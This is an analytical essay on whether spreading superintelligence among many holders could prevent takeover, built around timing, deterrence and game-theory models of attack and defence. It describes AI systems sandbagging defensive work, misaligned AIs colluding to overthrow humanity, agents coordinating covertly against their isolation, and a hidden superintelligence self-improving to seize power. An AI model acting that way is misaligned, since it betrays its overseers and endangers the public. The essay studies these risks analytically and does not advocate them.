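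On this view, defence looks hopeless because one actor in the story is already very far ahead. In a closer contest, the defenders would not need a complete victory, since a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI with a comfortable position to lose. Buterin names three conditions for this to work. The local authorities that run physical security must not all answer to the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to resist.

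Personal AI is meant to meet the last condition. An AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything might not need weapons, because it could convince people that defending themselves was unnecessary or even criminal. Buterin wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and warns them when someone is manipulating them. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and scams is an early, much simpler example. You would still face a better persuader, but your adviser would be only slightly less intelligent than it. Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools in time would be very difficult, and suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and certain company staff might be enough.

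Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that building a single AI hegemon is dangerous, and that hostility to open source becomes riskier if Buterin is right. His main objection is that the adviser would not exist, because in his scenario nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, and the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their rivals. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than that.

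In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Tom Davidson says a six-month lag seems tolerable, since taking over the world would involve physical infrastructure that takes years to build. If so, a world where just one laboratory solves alignment is much safer than it looks, and merging all the projects into one would be a mistake. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too long, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Their disagreement is about how long a more intelligent AI would need to mount a working attack, and there is very little evidence about that.

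Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raises a more practical problem in the same discussion. If defensive AI is supposed to keep ahead of harmful AI, he asks, why did nobody build an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared? People may be able to build a defence and still not build it, because no company expects to profit from it and no government thinks it urgent. Wide access to modifiable systems would let charities and volunteers try, but this would help much less with a defence that has to be installed in every building than with a phone app.

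### Would the strongest AIs take each other's side?

Defenders would also depend on AI to design their defences. Abram Demski, another participant, points out that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition. They could fail to invent protective equipment that would spoil their plans, or produce a poor version of it. Hundreds of companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. Lukas Finnveden adds that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably be able to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and dividing the spoils.

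Even honest systems could share blind spots. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat of the experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which five coding agents wrote 48 versions using 23 models. They also found substantial shared failures. A city that buys its defences from three suppliers may therefore find the same weakness in all three.

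Davidson suggests checking for deliberate sabotage by comparing the AI's work with people's. A company could ask its AI to list the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts to do the same. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Davidson admits that companies might not bother. Kokotajlo thinks the results would be too ambiguous to act on. An AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, much as a company can make a show of good governance while avoiding the reforms that would limit its power.

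Davidson questions whether misaligned AIs would make deals only with each other. One could offer to expose the rest in return for a reward, and a single defector might be enough to ruin the plot. People can also back their promises with courts and contracts that they intend to keep using, whereas AIs conspiring to break the law have less reason to trust one another, just as revolutionaries often turn on their allies after the revolution. Finnveden doubts that people would offer a large enough reward. He also thinks that once AIs were capable enough, people could no longer tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson grants that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making deals and that humans might not.

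AIs do not need to be superintelligent to coordinate without permission. Faisal reports that in the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The incident shows that closely related systems can find ways to work together, but it is weaker evidence that rival holders' AIs would do so, because these agents all came from one company.

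If alignment works, a personal AI will not betray its holder to join an AI conspiracy, but the holders themselves might conspire. In Kokotajlo's scenario, power collects in two centres, one American and one Chinese, and he notes that a deal between them would cut out the rest of the world. Two obedient superintelligences could carry out such a deal. Having many holders is better protection, because a cartel of fifty is harder to arrange and easier to betray than a cartel of two. Personal AI advisers also help, provided that people get them from someone other than the party they need protection from. An adviser meant to warn people of manipulation gives them little protection if a government or company is using the same system to persuade millions of them.

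### Muskets, strikes and votes

A rougher argument for spreading power is that rulers treat people well when those people can hurt them. It comes from a reply to the online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* The essay predicts that the United States and China will monopolise superintelligence to stop others from getting cheap weapons of mass destruction, and suggests that ordinary people would probably be all right. AI would make the world so rich that a few altruists among the rulers could give everyone an excellent life for a tiny share of their wealth. Other rulers might prefer to keep that share, but they would not dare to attack altruists who had the same weapons, just as the United States does not dare to overthrow the government of North Korea.

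The reply rejects nearly all of this. It argues that powerful people want to dominate others as well as help them, and that North Korea shows what happens when a government can threaten outsiders but its own citizens cannot threaten it. The masses were always economically valuable, it says, yet rulers exploited them until firearms let a peasant shoot a knight. It holds that democracy depends on ordinary people's ability to do harm, which it calls their "threat-value", and that spreading cheap offensive weapons is therefore good.

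History only partly supports this. After armed crowds overthrew the French king in February 1848, the new government gave all adult men the vote within weeks. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after needing millions of them to fight. But European armies were using handguns by the fifteenth century, and most European men could not vote until the nineteenth or twentieth. Kings could buy muskets in bulk, and drilled armies helped them suppress revolts. Prussia conscripted its young men for most of the nineteenth century while running elections in which a rich man's vote counted for much more than a poor man's. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without threatening violence.

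Workers have also won rights by refusing to work. A general strike in Belgium in 1893 led parliament to grant the vote to all adult men, although some still received extra votes. This fits the reply's observation that economic value alone does not protect people, since a slave's labour is valuable too. The Belgian workers had influence because they could withhold their labour together, more or less legally. Weapons and mass armies seem to have helped in some countries, but organisation and rulers' need for willing cooperation each mattered at least as much.

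A more serious difficulty in applying the lesson to superintelligence is that a weapon can restrain rulers without endangering everyone only if it is strong enough to deter oppression and too weak for one owner to cause a catastrophe. The musket met both conditions, since it could kill a knight but not the population of a continent. The reply's author thinks that future weapons will stay within that range, because bioweapons are slow and drones can fight drones. If the range is narrow or empty, any distribution of superintelligence that lets each person credibly threaten a government will also let some of them credibly threaten humanity. Tools that make people hard to spy on, deceive or coerce are probably better to spread, because they would provide some of the same independence with less danger.

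### Whom does a balance protect?

Even a stable balance may protect only those who take part in it. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria, wary of each other, kept their relative strength in line by dividing Poland among themselves. Poland was inside the European balance of power, yet it disappeared from the map. People who can only rent superintelligence, or who have no access to it, could be in a similar position, facing several powerful holders who restrain each other but have no particular reason to show restraint towards anyone else.

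Competition could make this worse by rewarding holders who spend nothing on other people. Suppose two holders start with equal wealth and each earn a return of 100 percent a year. One reinvests everything and doubles its wealth annually. The other gives away a tenth of its earnings, so its wealth grows by 90 percent a year. After 20 years the selfish holder is about 2.8 times as rich as the generous one, and after 50 years about 13 times. By then the generous holder's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 7 percent, even if neither holder has become crueler. Holders whose AIs stop to consult them would face the same pressure if rivals let theirs act without waiting.

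A monopolist could be generous forever because it has no competitors to fall behind. This favours monopoly, but only if the monopolist wants to be generous. Several holders could get a similar result by agreeing on a tax that all of them pay, since it would put none of them at a disadvantage, but they would have to enforce it on every holder, including foreign ones. Being poorer also matters less if richer holders cannot take what you have. If defence is easy, a generous holder can fall behind and still keep its people safe and comfortable. If attack is easy, the essay's altruists might survive by threatening retaliation, but everyone would then depend on the kind of threats that make small holders dangerous.

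Holders could also neglect people because they no longer need them. Governments and companies have long had to keep people reasonably content because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. According to the "gradual disempowerment" argument, as AI takes over those roles, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests, even if there is no coup and every machine obeys. Voters might keep all their formal rights while the officials they elect rely on automated systems for advice, revenue and force. The Belgian strikers would have had little influence over an employer whose machines could do all their jobs.

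The "intelligence curse" argument is based on an analogy with oil. Some governments that depend on oil revenue do little for their citizens, because they do not rely on a productive, taxpaying population. A government or company that depends on the output of AI might have the same weak incentive to invest in people. Norway avoided this problem. It was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. A country that settled who owns its AI wealth before most people lost their bargaining power might do equally well.

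Spreading superintelligence could protect people whose labour is no longer wanted, depending on what they receive. A household that owned a capable system and the computers to run it would have an income that didn't depend on its labour. It could also refuse to cooperate with a government that mistreated it. Its system might still be a very small competitor to a large company's. A household with a subscription would have to keep paying for it, and if its members had lost their jobs, they would depend on the state or the supplier for both their income and their AI.

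## Would the first to build superintelligence let a balance form?

Having many holders of superintelligence can protect people only if those holders get the chance to acquire it. The first party to build a superintelligence might use it to disable whoever was about to build the second. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's lag-attack-defense model, a leader prepares an attack while a follower prepares a defence, and the outcome depends on who finishes first.

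### The timing model

The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. Lag is how much later the follower's takeoff begins. Attack time and defence time are how long each side then needs to plan and carry out its move. An attack, by definition, permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. A finished defence blocks that attack and all later ones.

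Suppose a clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can strike after takeoff plus attack time. The follower is safe after lag plus takeoff plus defence time. Takeoff appears in both sums, so it cancels, and the leader ends up alone whenever

attack time < lag + defence time.

In this model, a longer takeoff delays the leader and the follower equally, just as a longer tunnel delays two trains equally, so the gap between them stays the same. A takeoff of five years instead of five days would give governments and the public more time to prepare, but it would not help the follower catch up.

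The inequality requires followers to defend faster than the leader can attack, by enough to make up the lag. If defence takes longer than attack, the follower loses even with no lag. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, any defence comes too late. These two rules give a minimum probability that the leader wins, without precise estimates of the three durations. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, someone expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, and spreads their credence over the six possible orderings of the durations. The orderings in which the leader is certain to win receive 92 percent of that credence.

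For a more exact figure, they treat each duration as a normal distribution. If the durations are independent, their variances add. With standard deviations of 3 for lag, 3 for attack and 1 for defence, the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.36. The chance of a unipolar outcome is then

Φ((lag + defence − attack) / 4.36),

where the three durations are averages and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first row of this table is their own example, and the other two apply the same formula. The unit could be days or weeks, as long as it is the same throughout.

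| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that the leader ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 20 | 3 | 32% |
| 17 | 20 | 3 | 50% |

Cutting the attack time by a third makes a monopoly about a hundred times as likely. A monopoly has even odds when the follower's lag plus the defence time equals the attack time. With a defence time of 3, the break-even lag is 17 if the attack takes 20, and 27 if it takes 30. The risk rises steeply around that lag. If the attack takes 20, a follower 12 units behind has a 13 percent chance of losing everything, and one 22 units behind has an 87 percent chance.

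These figures are much less precise than they look, because nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to attack, even to within a factor of ten. If all three standard deviations were five times as large, the 0.3 percent in the first row would become about 29 percent. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for making predictions.

Takeoff time matters again if the two sides' takeoffs differ in length. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the "alignment tax", which is what a developer gives up to make a system trustworthy. They describe it as a loss of capability, but it could also be a delay. If a careful follower's takeoff takes 5 units longer, that has the same effect as 5 more units of lag. The chance in the second row rises from 32 to about 75 percent, which makes a balance less likely. If the leader is the careful one, the chance falls to about 5 percent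 and a balance becomes more likely.

The shape of takeoff may matter too. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between competitors. Suppose an AI needs nine months to go from human level to doing most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI was doing most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reject this conclusion within their model, where a defence is either finished or not and the leader's growing strength makes no difference to it. They acknowledge that the shape would matter if success depended on the two sides' relative capability. Success probably does depend on that, at least for computer networks, since a barrier that keeps the leader out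 this month may not keep it out next month, when it is more capable.

### Would the leader want to attack?

So far the leader attacks automatically. In a fuller version of the model, the leader compares the value it places on winning (*V*), on attacking and failing (*F*), and on not attacking (*N*). If *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

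Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and peace is worth 60. If failure is worth nothing, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. If failure is worth 50, because nobody would punish a failed attack much, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than peace or failure, so they expect leaders almost always to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

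The model is meant for AIs that seek power for themselves and would see any rival as an obstacle. If alignment works and people direct the systems, those people decide whether to attack a rival, and most of them have other things to lose. A company that tried to disable a foreign competitor's computers and failed could face prosecution at home and might start a war. If it left the competitor alone, it might still become extremely rich. If peace is worth 90 to the company's owners, victory 100 and failure nothing, they would need to be at least 90 percent sure of success to justify attacking.

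A leader that can defend itself quickly has almost no reason to attack out of fear that the follower will attack later. If the leader works on defence instead, the follower's attack succeeds only when the lag plus the attack time is less than the defence time. In the second row of the table, the lag and attack time add up to 35 units and defence takes 3, so the follower's attack would fail. A leader that attacked in that case would be acting out of ambition. If defence took 40 units, the follower's attack could succeed, and fear would give the leader a real reason to attack first.

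Humans who hold superintelligence can also make deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs will not, for two reasons they take from Fearon's work on war: each side has a motive to misrepresent its strength, and nobody can hold the stronger side to its promise afterwards. Courts can enforce promises between companies in one country, but states have only treaties and inspections, which sometimes work. Misrepresentation is as bad a problem for people as for AIs, since AI companies keep their best systems secret.

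Obedience also removes a safeguard, since an intent-aligned system would not refuse to help its holder conquer others. The argument that leaders will usually hold back therefore depends on the character and circumstances of a few executives and officials, and diffusion was supposed to remove that dependence.

### Does a larger field help?

If there are several followers, the leader has to beat each one before it finishes its defence. The leader may need to divide its resources among the attacks, which would slow each attack. The nearest follower is usually the hardest to beat, so a dozen projects two years behind may protect the world less than a single project two weeks behind. Spreading last year's technology to thousands of people does not much change how quickly the leader has to act.

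Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attack, because a developer that might unknowingly be second has less chance of attacking successfully and more need of a defence. Openness among AI companies can reduce this uncertainty. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published internal data on OpenAI's progress to help developers agree on safety limits, and acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where the company stood. That clarity is valuable if rivals can strike a bargain and keep it, but otherwise it could show a leader that it is safe to attack.

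### When a small lead becomes a large one

A leader may not need to attack its rivals if it can outgrow them. Buterin argues in *Balance of power* that increasing returns to scale turn small leads into large ones. Suppose one holder has 110 units of resources and another has 100, and each grows every year by a percentage equal to its own resources. In the first year, the smaller holder grows by 100 percent and the larger by 110 percent. The larger holder's lead rises from 10 percent to 16 percent after one year, 27 percent after two and 57 percent after three. After four years, it has about two and a half times the resources of the smaller holder. If both grew at the same percentage rate, the lead would stay at 10 percent. If each added a flat 100 units a year, the lead would shrink to 2 percent after four years.

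The same distinction applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. If each doubling of ability makes the next one quicker, the lead of the first to start grows without limit. If each doubling takes equally long, a follower on the same path stays a fixed multiple behind. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, followers close the gap in relative terms.

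The length of each cycle determines how much a head start matters. If a leader is three months ahead and capability doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times. Early writers on the subject often imagined an AI that could rewrite itself in hours. Present-day systems usually improve through large training runs, which take three or four months each by outside estimates (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). A company three months ahead can't fit many of those into its lead. But it can improve the software around a model much faster, since that requires no retraining, and a future system might learn continuously instead of being replaced by a newly trained model.

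The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. A cyberattack on competing laboratories might take days, but winning elections or accumulating enough money to buy up the world's chips would probably take years, even with excellent advice, because voters, courts and factories would still move slowly. The leader would also have to wait for new power stations and chip plants to be built. A lead of a few months therefore looks decisive mainly if the leader has a quick way to use it that others can't stop.

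### Coalitions against a leader

The followers can also combine. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the largest empire's extra land gives it more science and more soldiers, which help it take still more land. This growing advantage usually wins the game against computer opponents, but it often fails against humans because they foresee the outcome and join forces against the leader.

A coalition can balance the leader only while the lead is small compared with the number of rivals. If capability doubles every month, a leader three months ahead is eight times as capable as each follower, so eight equal followers could match it together. If capability doubles every week, matching the same three-month lead would take more than 8,000 followers. Coalitions also take time to form and to start winning. Between 1792 and 1815, France's enemies formed seven coalitions, and the first five lost.

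Adding up the members' strength may overstate what a coalition can do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after four months. Large numbers help much more when a task divides into many parts, as guarding buildings does, than when somebody has to think of the one good move. Control of something the leader needs, such as chips, electricity or territory, may therefore help a coalition more than its combined intelligence.

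Members of a large coalition of companies or states quarrel with each other, while a single holder's AI copies could all follow the same instructions and share information very quickly. The holder might therefore keep the advantages of size long after a human empire or corporation would have become unwieldy. Followers would do best to organise before the lead is obvious, but they would then have the least reason to think it necessary.

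### How far apart are the leaders?

By public measures, the leading companies are close. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. An earlier comparison by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch's two scores for Fable 5.1 differ by two points, as much as Astra and Fable 5.1 differ in Lee's comparison, so the order at the top means little. Lee also found that Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164, so which company leads may depend on the kind of attack.

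Converting points into time requires a rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, takes a trend of 29 points a year from METR's graph of a related index for Anthropic's models. If Epoch's index rises at a similar rate, two points equal about three and a half weeks of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by November. Its eight-point gain over Fable 5.1 equals more than three months of progress at the same rate, so the gain from one release can be several times the usual gap between companies.

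The lead has also changed hands. In late 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in front. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. This is encouraging for a balance, because a small lead would have kept growing if increasing returns already dominated.

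Those further behind the leaders are in a worse position. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In the timing model, a lag that long means the open model's users lose to an attack that takes three months, however good they are at defence. Hardware is also very unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The data support a balance among about three American companies much better than one among countries or individuals.

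### Is progress speeding up?

These lags become more dangerous if AI is improving faster. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before any training by reward. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5 to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Three months of progress at the new rate equals about 21 months at the old one. A plan that gives the public each model three months late would therefore leave a much larger gap than it would have in 2024.

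A less dramatic explanation is that the steep drop came from people's delayed work and a stock of computing power already available for it, so the pace should settle down. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that broke the trend as two years of research arriving at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to an internal model, which is consistent with either explanation.

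Loss is also a poor measure of who is ahead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve, but companies split text into units differently and test on different data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

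Better evidence on self-improvement comes from Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigators examined the data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and found no strong diminishing returns. nostalgebraist doubts the attribution because OpenAI had a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Perhaps Anthropic was just late to the same improvement in reinforcement learning. If so, others can copy it and the lead should not last. If AI is in fact speeding up its own development, whoever has the best internal AI researcher gains the most, and followers have less time than the historical gaps suggest.

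### The models nobody else can use

All the comparisons between companies above leave out systems that their developers have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen sources. One unreleased version of Claude had reportedly already proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely, and some proposed keeping the strongest ones inside the companies and selling narrower products for science, mathematics or business.

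Nobody outside knows how many months the gap is. dprkay estimated that two internal Anthropic models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. But dprkay takes these to be versions of the same underlying models, so we can't infer much from the comparison about a newer generation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have answered the question, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This is a sensible precaution against spreading dangerous know-how, but it also lengthens the followers' lag and prevents them from measuring it.

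The companies also have an advantage in computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that they use their own systems with 10,000 times more computing power than members of the public do.

Under a plan based on public access, the supplier therefore partly decides how long the lag is. A customer's lag lasts until the company releases something comparable to its own system. If it never does, any attack would take less time than the lag. Fear of misuse pushes companies towards withholding such a release. The main check on a company that kept a much stronger system for itself would be another company with a similar secret, or a government able to inspect both.

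Public access can still give defenders an early start. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest automating the search for software flaws and repairing them before anyone can attack. In the timing model, a head start is subtracted from the follower's defence time. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 20 and a defence time of 3, a head start of ten units reduces the chance of a monopoly from 32 percent back to 0.3 percent, exactly offsetting the faster attack. Defenders can get this head start without the leader's best model, as long as theirs is good enough to find the flaws that the leader would use. How often a weaker model would be good enough is uncertain, since a much stronger system may find flaws that weaker ones miss.

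### Protection from good leaders too

Defenses that protect followers from the leader work whatever the leader's intentions are. Patched networks, independent police forces and a public that is hard to manipulate would obstruct a decent holder trying to shut down a reckless competitor as much as they would obstruct a dictator's superintelligence. Someone who thinks a sole superintelligence would probably be bad should even want the second-placed project to hurry, because a shorter lag gives the winner less time to entrench itself. Someone who expects the leader to be trustworthy, and the tenth holder not to be, should want a longer lag.

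Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own advice has a version of this problem. More projects mean shorter lags between them and a better chance that no single system takes over. But more projects also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to find and disable one before it escapes, and they leave nobody with the power to stop the most careless project.

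## Can deterrence keep the peace among many holders?

When nobody has the power to stop a reckless project, holders have to restrain one another. One way is deterrence, which means convincing a would-be attacker that the punishment will outweigh the gain. The prospect of prison deters a burglar in this way, whereas a good lock is a defence because it makes the burglary fail. Deterrence can work even where defence would fail, so the case for many holders depends on it most if superintelligence makes attacking easy.

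### How peaceful parties come to attack each other

Countries that all want peace can still frighten each other into war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), begins with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters catch the stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit, and voicing that distrust makes the others doubt too.

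States also face the security dilemma, in which much of what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

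If a dollar spent on attack takes more than a dollar to offset, rivals tend to get into an arms race. If forces that strike first do much better than forces that wait, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. Beliefs about these advantages matter as much as the facts. In 1914 Europe's generals remembered Bismarck's quick victories and thought that whoever moved first would win. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Holders of superintelligence would have no earlier war to learn from and could easily make the same mistake.

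Fortifications reassure other countries because they can't be used to invade. Russia's railways had a wider gauge than its neighbours', which slowed any army crossing the border in either direction. It is much harder to tell whether AI is meant for defence or attack. A company searching widely used software for flaws may be planning to repair them or to exploit them, and outsiders would see the same computers running in both cases. The air filters and sensors that Buterin recommends are more clearly defensive. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could cripple one side without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win.

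Jervis also expects a world of small states to suffer more from this problem than a world of large ones. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbours intend. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain was relaxed about upheavals on the Continent because the sea protected it, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. This counts against very broad diffusion, since a small company with a superintelligence is much less able to withstand an attack than the United States or China.

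### How many holders can afford to wait?

A made-up example shows how the number of holders affects deterrence. Suppose all holders must choose simultaneously, and only once, whether to wait or strike. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Nobody else strikes | Somebody else strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 3 | 0 |
| You strike | 2 | 1 |

Every holder likes peace best. Let *q* be the chance that all the other holders wait. Waiting is worth 3*q* on average, and striking is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Waiting is at least as good as striking only if *q* is at least one half.

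Suppose each of the others independently has a 1 percent chance of striking, through malice, error or panic. With *n* holders, *q* is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. For 69 holders that is 50.5 percent, so waiting is best. Adding a seventieth, even one no more hostile than the rest, lowers *q* to just under 50 percent, so striking becomes best. Since every holder can do this calculation, the chance that each one strikes will soon rise above 1 percent. Even with 69 holders, who all do best by waiting, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one strikes.

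The limit depends heavily on what a lone striker gains and on how badly an attack hurts those who waited:

| Change to the example | Most holders for whom waiting is best |
|---|---|
| No change | 69 |
| Each holder has a 0.1 percent chance of striking | 693 |
| Striking alone pays 2.5 | 41 |
| Striking alone pays 2.9 | 10 |
| Striking alone pays more than 3 | None, not even two |
| Waiting while another strikes pays 0.5 | 110 |
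| Waiting while another strikes pays 1 | No limit |

If a lone striker gets 4, striking is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. That is 1 more than waiting, whatever the others do. Even two holders who trusted each other completely would each do better by striking. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Deterrence helps by reducing what a striker expects to gain, while defence helps by leaving the victims better off. If the victims do as well by waiting as by joining the fight, they have no reason to strike out of fear, however many holders there are. The example leaves out warnings, negotiations and later retaliation, which keep the peace in most real conflicts. Leaving them out is realistic only if one strike could settle the conflict.

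### Would the first to attack win?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks it probably could. His essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) predicts that the first advanced systems will follow orders, because the people in charge like power and because obedience seems easier to engineer than good values. The first holder could try to stop anyone else from building one. But if progress is fairly slow, the holder would have to rely on sabotage and constant monitoring, which might fail or provoke a nuclear war. If the holder hesitates, others will get obedient systems too.

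Sooner or later, somebody orders a superintelligence to hide, improve itself and take over. It builds self-replicating factories, underground or away from Earth if necessary, and develops weapons until one is good enough. Herd calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once, with more and more players, in which the first to attack probably wins. In terms of the example above, he is claiming that striking alone is worth more than 3.

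Herd's argument depends on decent holders growing more slowly than ruthless ones. Suppose a hidden holder starts with a thousandth of everyone else's combined resources and doubles them every month, while the others, who don't want to cover the countryside with factories, double theirs every year. The hidden holder catches up in about 11 months. If the others also double every month, it stays at a thousandth of their total. One critic of the essay objected along these lines that exponential growth should help defenders as much as attackers. Herd replied that the worst people would be the first to go all out, since better ones would hesitate to turn even the Moon over to military production. He conceded that the dynamics were complicated and the truth unknown.

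A hidden factory would also need machines, materials and a great deal of energy, and at first it would have to get them from an economy that other people can observe. No existing factory comes close to copying itself in a month. Herd's scenario therefore requires a revolution in robotics as well as in intelligence, and a single holder would have to be able to use it before others noticed.

After discussing the essay with readers, Herd concluded that the world might survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the systems found ways to coordinate that no human had thought of. He also came to expect that the first groups with advanced AI would try to stop it spreading, even at considerable risk. He hopes they would declare a global moratorium and share the benefits of superintelligence widely, but not the ability to direct it.

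### The attacker's dilemma

Naci Cankaya, who works on monitoring AI hardware, argues for a stable world of many powers in a 2026 essay listed in PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage*. Cankaya says that a secret attacker has to avoid every mistake, while the defender may need to notice only one. Cankaya is responding to security experts, who often say that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

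Suppose an attack gains *G* if nobody detects it and costs the attacker *L* in punishment if somebody does. With a detection chance of *d*, the attacker can expect (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. That is negative, so a calculating attacker holds back, when

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the punishment is nine times as large as the gain, a detection chance just above 10 percent is enough to deter the crime. If the two are equal, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Societies can therefore tolerate poor detection as long as punishment is severe and crime is not too rewarding.

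Larger attacks are also easier to notice, since they involve more steps and more people who might talk. If 100 people join a plot and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, there is an 87 percent chance that somebody will. Cankaya gives the example of Edward Snowden, who revealed secret American surveillance programmes. Defenders can add to the attacker's uncertainty by hiding how much they can see.

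Superintelligence would weaken several parts of this argument. A holder could replace the 100 people with 100 obedient copies of an AI, none of which would talk. The formula also assumes that detection cancels the gain. If the attacker keeps the gain even when caught, deterrence requires *d* > *G*/*L*, so even certain detection fails when the gain is larger than the punishment. Someone who expects to rule the world afterwards may believe the gain is that large.

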